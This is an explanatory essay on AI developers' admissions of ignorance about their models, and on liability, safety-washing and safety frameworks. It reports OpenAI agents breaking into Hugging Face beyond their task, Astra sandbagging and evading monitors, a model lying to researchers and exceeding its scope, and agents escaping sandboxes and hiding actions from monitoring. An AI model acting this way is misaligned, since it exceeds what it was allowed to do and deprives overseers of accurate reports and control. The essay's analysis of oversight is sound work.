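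Schrems's case has moved slowly. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024. In June OpenAI replied to his access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority considered that the case was not for Austria alone, and by January 2025 it was with a complaints unit at the Irish regulator, which supervises OpenAI in Europe. noyb's list of its AI cases still showed the case as pending two years and five months after it was filed. noyb also lists Holmen's complaint as pending, with the Irish regulator in the lead.

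Other European action has done little to settle the matter. A task force of European regulators concluded that OpenAI's warnings about false answers were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Italy fined OpenAI 15 million euros for several breaches of the GDPR, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI has not persuaded European regulators that its technical limits excuse it, though it has paid little in penalties. For a person waiting to have a false biography corrected, the delay may matter as much as whether regulators accept that excuse.

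### The word "rogue"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the press wrote about models that had gone "rogue". Sam Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this", according to The National.

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". By her account, Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its security flaws, then found out it was OpenAI. She had expected talk of prison, and complained that people were discussing the capabilities and roguishness of models and "not what OpenAI just did".

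Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked people to imagine a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand transparency, accountability and stronger protection against the next spill, rather than "marvel at the engineering of the new chemical".

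Chaudhry's comparison is fairer to OpenAI than Gebru's, and it is also the stronger criticism. Gebru's wording suggests that the company directed the attack, but nobody had told the agents to go after Hugging Face. That would matter to a prosecutor, because hacking laws generally punish people who mean to gain access without permission. A chemical company, however, can be held responsible for a leak it never intended. It made the substance, chose the container and knew the danger, and in many countries it would have to pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

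Calling a model "rogue" implies that a trusted subordinate broke the rules and that the company is one of the injured parties. This is a poor excuse even with human employees, since a bank with a rogue trader still has to cover the losses and explain its lack of supervision. It is weaker with software because the company built the system as well as putting it to work.

In September a column in MIT Technology Review made two of the same complaints. As summarised in InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), it said that terms such as "rogue models" treat software as though it acted for itself and can draw attention away from the companies that make it. It also said that cybersecurity experts saw the break-ins more as a case of OpenAI neglecting basic security practices than of machines acting alone.

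The experts' explanation and the "rogue" explanation can both be true, because an agent can do something nobody asked for and the company can still have given it too much freedom. People go wrong when they blame only the agent, as Nissenbaum predicted they would. Her comparison to a bullet fits only partly, because a bullet goes where somebody aims it and these agents did not. But it would be odd if a company owed less care over a product because it chooses its own targets.

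In its written reasoning, one of the agents seems to admit that it knew the exploit was out of scope, but that reasoning may not show why it acted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into a question. The models often used the suggestion and then wrote a justification that left it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Other researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem, and Barez and colleagues still consider written reasoning useful for monitoring, though it is weaker as proof of why a model acted. An investigator who wants to know whether OpenAI was at fault would learn more from the company's own records of what it had seen in earlier tests, what limits it had set and who approved them.

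It is less clear that the word "rogue" reduced public blame of OpenAI. Nissenbaum's argument comes from moral philosophy and does not estimate how strong the effect is, and some of the reactions to the disclosure point the other way. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called the news "extremely alarming" and asked for independent testing and disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory. People who believe a machine has escaped its makers' control may well ask why the makers were allowed to build it. The language could still have helped OpenAI by moving the discussion from what the company had done wrong to what the whole industry should do next.

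### The defence that the AI acted alone

Companies have tried a version of the "rogue" argument in legal disputes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

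California has since barred defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 became law in October 2025, after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

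The rule is narrow, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people. Suppose a language model on a pharmacy's website tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, and the patient falls ill. If the patient sues the developer, the developer may not argue that the model acted on its own, but it may argue that the patient would have fallen ill anyway, that the pharmacy ignored the developer's instructions, or that no reasonable developer could have foreseen such an answer.

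That last argument is an admission of ignorance, and the law still allows it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had pressed for this. They told legislators they understood the wish to stop companies from blaming an autonomous machine, but feared the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate clarified the text a few days before the final vote.

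In a negligence lawsuit, the developer would still have trouble with the argument. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. A developer cannot predict which patient will get a wrong answer about which medicines, but it knows that models invent facts and that people ask them about their health. Such errors are not a surprise, even if the developer cannot explain them afterwards. The argument is more convincing when a model causes a kind of harm nobody has seen before, but it can probably work only the first time. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer whose agents broke into another company during a test would struggle to call the break-in unforeseeable.

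The new law may change little in practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators, says there were no examples of defendants succeeding with the defence, and cites Air Canada as one that tried it and failed. It also warns that removing the defence might make plaintiffs more likely to win and encourage more of them to sue. Both claims could be true if the defence had mainly worked outside court, by persuading injured people that they could not win. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to act early rather than wait decades while large companies tried out new legal theories that blamed the AI.

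### Defects that nobody could find

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm the defect causes, whether or not the maker was at fault. Cooper and colleagues had recommended this kind of liability, called strict liability, for harms to which many people contribute. Under it, the companies best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, instead of victims having to bear it as "bad luck".

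Strict liability does not help a victim who can't prove that the product was defective, and this is hardest to prove when no one can explain the model. The EU's product liability directive therefore lowers the burden of proof when a product's technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm. The victim then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court presumes it unless the maker proves otherwise. A company that tells a European court that nobody can explain its model would help the victim show that proof is excessively difficult.

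The directive also lets a maker escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems to suit a developer who pleads ignorance, but the test is what anyone could have known, so a company's own failure to look does not help it. Individual countries may exclude the defence.

Much will depend on how courts define the defect. If the defect is a pattern in the weights that made a model call two medicines safe, no one could have found it, and the defence might succeed. If the defect is that the model sometimes gives confident but false medical answers, everyone in the industry knew about it. The broader definition seems more sensible, because buyers experience the false answer and not the pattern. But a company could reasonably reply that the broader definition makes every language model defective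 from the day it goes on sale.

The directive would not have helped Schrems, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, not a wrong birthday. Holmen could use it only if the false story had harmed his health. Both have to rely on privacy or defamation law.

### Admissions as evidence

An admission of ignorance can also work against the company that makes it. The Canadian investigators quoted an OpenAI co-founder on the company's decision to launch ChatGPT. The co-founder said its main worry had been accuracy, "because the model likes to fabricate things", but it went ahead because other language models were already available and limited tests had suggested ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than those. PPC Land reports that OpenAI did not dispute the statement.

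Readers of technology news probably found the remark refreshingly frank. To a regulator, it showed that OpenAI knew before the launch that the product made things up, that its tests were limited, and that its standard was to do better than its competitors. Proving carelessness requires showing what the company knew or should have known, which is usually difficult because the evidence is in the company's own files. A public admission provides that evidence without anyone needing access to the files.

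An admission hurts a company more when it is specific. A court learns almost nothing about any particular danger from "No one fully understands the consequences of this," but "The model likes to fabricate things" describes the fault behind Schrems's wrong birthday and Holmen's invented murder conviction. If companies made admissions mainly to avoid blame, they would be wise to keep them vague, and many of the best-known ones are vague. But a chief executive speaking to a general audience has other reasons to be vague, so this is only weak evidence that the vagueness is calculated.

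An admission can also protect a company if the person at risk sees it in time. Because OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes, it can argue that a user who relied on an answer without checking it was partly at fault, and California law leaves room for that argument. Cooper and colleagues call a similar tactic making a scapegoat of the user, and cite Tesla's response to accidents involving Autopilot. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI's warnings were not prominent, did not consistently tell users to verify facts, and did not indicate how accurate the answers were about people. A warning does even less for someone in Holmen's position, because other people may read a false story about him whether or not he has ever agreed to ChatGPT's terms.

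The warnings about runaway AI that companies give investors carry the same double risk, since a victim's lawyer can quote them too. If frank statements regularly turned up as evidence, lawyers would advise executives to make fewer of them, and the public would learn less about the dangers. A company might also decide not to run a test whose results could embarrass it. The Canadian findings suggest skipping such tests would be a bad strategy, because the regulators faulted OpenAI for never measuring how accurate its models' statements about people were.

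## When an admission takes the place of action

When a company admits that it does not understand its models, people may expect it to act, for example by spending more on research, testing for longer or delaying a release. Critics who accuse developers of safety-washing say that the admission often replaces such action, so that the company sounds responsible and gains trust while its work goes on as before.

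This charge is easier to check than hype or blame-shifting because it depends more on what companies do than on what audiences think. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did plenty that critics and defenders could each cite. In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing models if its safeguards fell behind. In August and September OpenAI halted some of its training and gave up a model it had planned to release.

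### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

A company is "greenwashing" when it makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. Critics of technology companies adapted the word to ethics first, as "ethics-washing". In the late 2010s, after scandals over disinformation, privacy and biased software, companies such as Google and Microsoft published ethical principles and set up ethics boards. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-washing as talking about ethics to disarm critics and hold off government regulation, without any commitment to behave ethically.

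Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, argued that by appearing more ethical than it is, a company can distract people from what is going wrong, leave its behaviour unchanged, save money and win goodwill. He used the term ethics lobbying for companies' use of ethics to delay, weaken or avoid legislation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, gave an example from a conference panel, where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with no legal basis. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against dismissing ethics because companies have abused the word.

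Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, applied the idea to AI companies that exaggerate their commitment to safety. They may, for example, focus on whichever kind of safety is convenient or confuse safety with other qualities that customers like. She worried that this would give people a false sense of security and make genuine safety work harder to recognise.

A company that says "we do not fully understand our models" has promised nothing, so a journalist cannot catch it breaking its word, as one could if it had adopted an ethical principle such as treating people fairly. Critics who want to call the admission safety-washing therefore have to look at what the company did afterwards.

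### Progress in ability, presented as progress in safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word in a more technical sense. Developers report their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or how well answers match what people want. If a larger model scores higher only because it is better at everything, its developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

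To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics and medicine. They rescaled the scores on each test to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it is its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

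Two popular tests of alignment largely measure general ability. Scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1 per cent. Ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the alignment tests were about as closely related to general ability as another ability test would be. Higher scores may still reflect real benefits, since a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, but a developer would have raised its scores by building a bigger model, whether or not it cared about safety.

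Safety-washing, in Ren's sense, means claiming progress in safety that a developer has not made. A developer that admits ignorance claims no progress, so a correlation cannot expose it. The admission would count as safety-washing only if the company gained trust from it, did not change its conduct, and faced weaker or later outside rules as a result. If the company gained trust and then changed its conduct, it earned that trust. If it changed nothing and nobody believed it, the admission achieved nothing but did little harm.

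Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the admission, so the best available test is whether it gave up something it wanted, such as time, money or a product.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise suited a company that did not know how soon its models would become dangerous, because keeping it did not depend on predicting the date.

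Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Semafor reported that a board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". It also reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others trained and sold models without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

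This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise saying that a pause would let rivals get ahead. To a sceptic, it looks as if Anthropic kept the promise only until it might have had an effect. Anthropic could answer that it is more honest to drop a promise openly than to keep one it no longer intends to honour.

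Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for external review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Wagner had proposed six criteria for telling serious commitments from thin ones, including independent oversight and a stable list of standards. External review makes the policy better on oversight. It does worse on stability, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in under five months. The July version kept the roadmap, the risk reports and the external review. Anthropic thus promised to tell the public more about the risks but committed itself less firmly to acting on them, as critics of safety-washing would expect.

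Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. But in June, soon after admitting that its safeguards were too weak to prevent serious misuse, it released the stronger Mythos 5, though apparently not yet widely. Under the 2023 policy, that admission would have raised the question of whether Anthropic had to stop.

### Scorecards of promises kept

The Future of Life Institute counted the change against Anthropic in its AI Safety Index, for which a panel of reviewers grades developers. In the July 2026 results, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their systems approached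 certain danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

The institute campaigns for regulation and its grades depend on judgement, but they suggest that frankness has not earned the companies much trust among people who follow them closely. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, thought the admissions made the companies' conduct look worse, complaining that they acknowledge the great risks of superintelligence and keep racing to build it.

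The companies that warn most did better on an older scorecard. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies that signed a set of safety promises in 2023 and 2024, based on what they had made public. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten and about 53 per cent for all 16.

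The gap is large, and none of the ten scored above 60 per cent. Some of the gap may come from paperwork, since the association publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with such commitments. The scorecard also dates from August 2025, before most of the events that critics now cite. And the two scorecards measure different things. The White House promises were a fixed list, whereas the companies wrote their own promises to pause and could rewrite them, so a company that drops a promise before having to keep it will never be listed as breaking it.

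### How "cannot rule out" became a duty

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety framework first published in December 2023, rates the danger a model poses in hacking as "High" or "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

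On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

Outside a safety framework, "we cannot rule it out" commits a company to nothing. Inside one, it can matter, depending on how the company treats a model when tests can't determine whether it is above the framework's threshold. If a company restricts only models that are clearly above the threshold, it has a reason to test badly, because weak tests leave more models in doubt. OpenAI treated the doubtful case much as it would have treated a proven one, which gave it a reason to find out, because a convincing negative result would have lifted the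 restrictions.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor Astra in every application where the model could act as an agent, including during training.

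The monitoring follows the same principle on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the most serious alarms go to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

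The uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have been exposed to some of the material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it built an attack on a well-defended browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

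In August, OpenAI admitted a specific gap in its knowledge, restricted the model because of it, and closed the gap within a month. Sam Altman's remark on 1 September that no one fully understands the consequences of AI had no similar effect, because no test could settle it and no rule depended on it.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The framework allowed this because the company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to these abilities and planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused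 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model itself, though OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts for abuse.

OpenAI had defined the threshold, run the tests, built the safeguards and judged them good enough. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes such frameworks as relying on the public to trust companies at each of these stages. In August the arrangement led to real restraint, but it might not when the evidence is easier to dismiss or a rival is about to release a better model.

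OpenAI also went ahead with the release despite a gap in monitoring that it described the same day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability", or how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from its written reasoning, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. It could deliberately do badly on tests without detection when researchers told it to, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

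OpenAI replied that researchers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors in most of these tests, and that Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

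These results are encouraging, but each has a weakness. If the warnings depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that writes down less incriminating information would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. The test with tempting targets is stronger evidence because it measures actions. But Astra also solved some of the tasks honestly, and a more capable model has less need to cheat. Ren and colleagues warn about this kind of improvement, in which a gain in ability appears as a gain in safety.

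The fall in monitorability is the part of the Astra launch that comes closest to the critics' charge. OpenAI disclosed the problem clearly and promised to keep investigating, but it did not postpone the release to solve it. The company extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra where the model had access to tools, which it said took significant computing power. That helps, but part of the extra monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which had become less informative.

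### The pauses and the shelved model

In 2026, OpenAI tried to hold back its own work only after something had gone wrong. The July attack on Hugging Face led to stoppages in training, and training stopped again in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
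| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, following the July attack | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI resumed both and kept the models off the internet |
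| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI scrapped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

A two-week pause is short, but OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack. The need to repair its own security after an embarrassing break-in explains much of the July and August work better than any admission about how little OpenAI understood, and keeping untrusted code away from the internet is normal practice in any case. But OpenAI also placed extra restrictions on Astra, which had no part in the attack, because of what it could not rule out.

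Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped their environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The pause was therefore useful, and the search might have embarrassed the company.

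Outsiders could confirm only part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

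The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss as a repair. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as treating ethics as a matter of reputation while product plans and release dates determine the real decisions, but in this case safety test results changed a release date.

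OpenAI also had commercial reasons to scrap GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. Customers would not want to pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the result. Because safety and product quality both favored scrapping the model, the decision shows that OpenAI acts on bad test results, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a dangerous model were also an excellent product. GPT-6.2 followed within two months, and OpenAI promoted its low price and its skill with documents and spreadsheets.

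OpenAI found that GPT-6.1, Astra's more capable successor, did not respect its limits well enough. This is relevant to the doubts about Astra's good test results, because it suggests that Astra's improvement was not only a by-product of greater ability. If it had been, GPT-6.1 should have done better.

In November TRT Haber, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more advanced than those they had released and were struggling to control them. It said people at the companies and researchers were discussing whether to keep the most advanced future models for internal use, or even to stop training new ones. Discussing these steps commits a company to little, and keeping models internal would not necessarily make them safe, since the July attack came from a test that OpenAI was running itself.

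### What the companies spend

A company that says it does not understand its models could show that it intends to by publishing how much it devotes to that research. OpenAI's August post gives a figure for monitoring but none for interpretability research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. It has not said how much of its computing it monitors, and outsiders cannot check the estimate.

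Some of that money does go towards looking inside the model. The monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word or fragment of a word and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. A detector can learn which internal patterns tend to accompany trouble without explaining why they do, so it can be useful to a company that understands its models no better than before. Anthropic has a public target for its interpretability research, but outsiders can't tell from it how many people are working towards it.

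Floridi thought that companies often try to look ethical by spending a fraction of what it would take to solve the problem. Outsiders could test whether AI developers do this if the developers published how many staff and how much computing they devote to interpretability and to developing new models. The comparison would be imperfect because some research serves both purposes, but a company could not improve its figures just by expressing concern.

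### Rules from outside

The evidence is thinnest for the claim that admissions weaken or delay regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 to discuss the threat of government action against smoking. They chose to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the scientific findings directly, and "More research is needed" became their slogan. Kayser-Bril thinks the AI industry uses a different method, flooding public debate with possible future risks.

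Cigarette makers pointed to missing knowledge, as AI developers who admit ignorance do now, but they wanted people to think their product might be safe, which was a reason for legislators to wait. AI developers mostly say their product might be dangerous, which is a reason for legislators to act, and after the Hugging Face attack at least one member of Congress called for mandatory testing. The comparison fits better when an executive argues that nobody understands AI well enough yet to write rules for it. To show that admissions of ignorance had taken the place of action, a critic would need to identify a bill that legislators dropped or softened because a company had persuaded them it was handling the uncertainty itself.

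Voluntary frameworks may have helped bring about rules. GovAI writes that they served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But Floridi warned that companies can influence legislators to pass laws that suit them better than those they would otherwise have faced.

The history of Anthropic's policy shows a weakness in laws that require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer decides much of what such a law requires, so it can remove a promise to pause from its framework and still comply. Legislators who want to prevent this would have to write the conditions for a pause into the law, including what a developer must do when it cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold.

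## The case that the admissions are candid

OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a danger, which is hard to explain if every admission of ignorance is just talk. A simpler explanation is that developers say they do not understand their models because they don't. People who hold this view point out that people with nothing to sell say the same, that the technical papers agree, and that the admissions hurt the companies that make them. These arguments are stronger for some admissions than for others, and the difference is large between two that Anthropic's founders made in 2025, an essay by Dario Amodei and a speech by Jack Clark.

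### People outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton has left Google and has no product to promote, so he is an obvious person to cite in support of the developers' candour. He was a senior adviser to the international review that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. They wrote that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", and added in the next sentence that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, a point the industry is unlikely to have suggested. Advisers do not vouch for every line of such a document, but they also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI, who would have been likely to object to an exaggeration.

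Sceptics reply, with some reason, that these people belong to one community and share its assumptions. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, is also a senior adviser on *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research that appeared in November. The survey states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and one of its authors works at Anthropic. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed the international report before publication. James Manyika, the Google executive who had talked about Bengali on 60 Minutes, also reviewed it informally. Interpretability researchers have a stake too, since a large gap in understanding is a good reason to fund them.

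Outsiders may also be repeating what the companies told them. Hinton took his story about the chatbot that copied itself from a paragraph in an Anthropic system card. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* tells policymakers that "AI companies" project it could take 5 to 10 years to understand models' internals reliably. Its source is Amodei's essay. A legislator who read both the report and the essay could easily think that the industry and an independent think tank had separately reached the same estimate.

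This is a serious problem for forecasts, but a smaller one for the claim that nobody can explain the models now, because outsiders can test that claim. Many capable models have public weights, so any university laboratory can try to explain their answers, and a researcher who succeeded would become famous. The leading commercial models are harder to check. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which the companies don't give to outsiders. A company could in theory understand its own models far better than anyone understands the public ones, but it would have a financial reason to reveal this, because banks and hospitals would pay a great deal for that understanding.

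The best evidence against the idea of a closed community comes from the Trump administration. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, set out to remove regulation and speed up the use of AI, so the White House had no reason to make the technology sound alarming. The plan nevertheless says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on interpretability under the Pentagon's research agency. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, one of the plan's three authors was David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering three months after the plan came out.

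Even America's AI Action Plan is not entirely independent of AI developers. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission to the White House. But Sacks and his co-authors could have left the sentence out, and they had political reasons to do so.

Shared assumptions probably affect what experts conclude from this ignorance more than whether they think it exists. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the first edition of the international review, objects that the experts concentrated on technical remedies but accepts their account of how poorly those remedies work. People well outside the community thus agree that nobody can yet explain most of what a large model does, without agreeing that the model is dangerous or that it resembles a living thing.

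### What Amodei admitted

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose those words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Eryk Salvaggio, who thinks talk of black boxes often misleads, considers this central admission accurate in context.

He traced several dangers to this. Developers cannot rule out deception by questioning a model, which he compared to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. They also learn which tricks defeat a model's safeguards only as people find them, one at a time.

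Most admissions of ignorance are vague, but Amodei described how far the research had got. Early researchers hoped that each artificial neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, would stand for one idea. A few did, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Anthropic's explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

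To separate the combinations, researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The model's internal activity at a given moment is a list of numbers, x. The tool learns a large set of fixed patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where each f measures how strongly a pattern is present. In its basic form, its training minimises

‖x − Σfᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets how heavily. The tool therefore learns to describe each moment with a few patterns, and people can often recognise what a pattern stands for. Amodei mentions one that stands for music that expresses discontent.

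Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so by his estimate the company had found at most about 3 per cent. Researchers had also traced a small number of chains of patterns by hand, out of what they expected to be millions. In one, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin.

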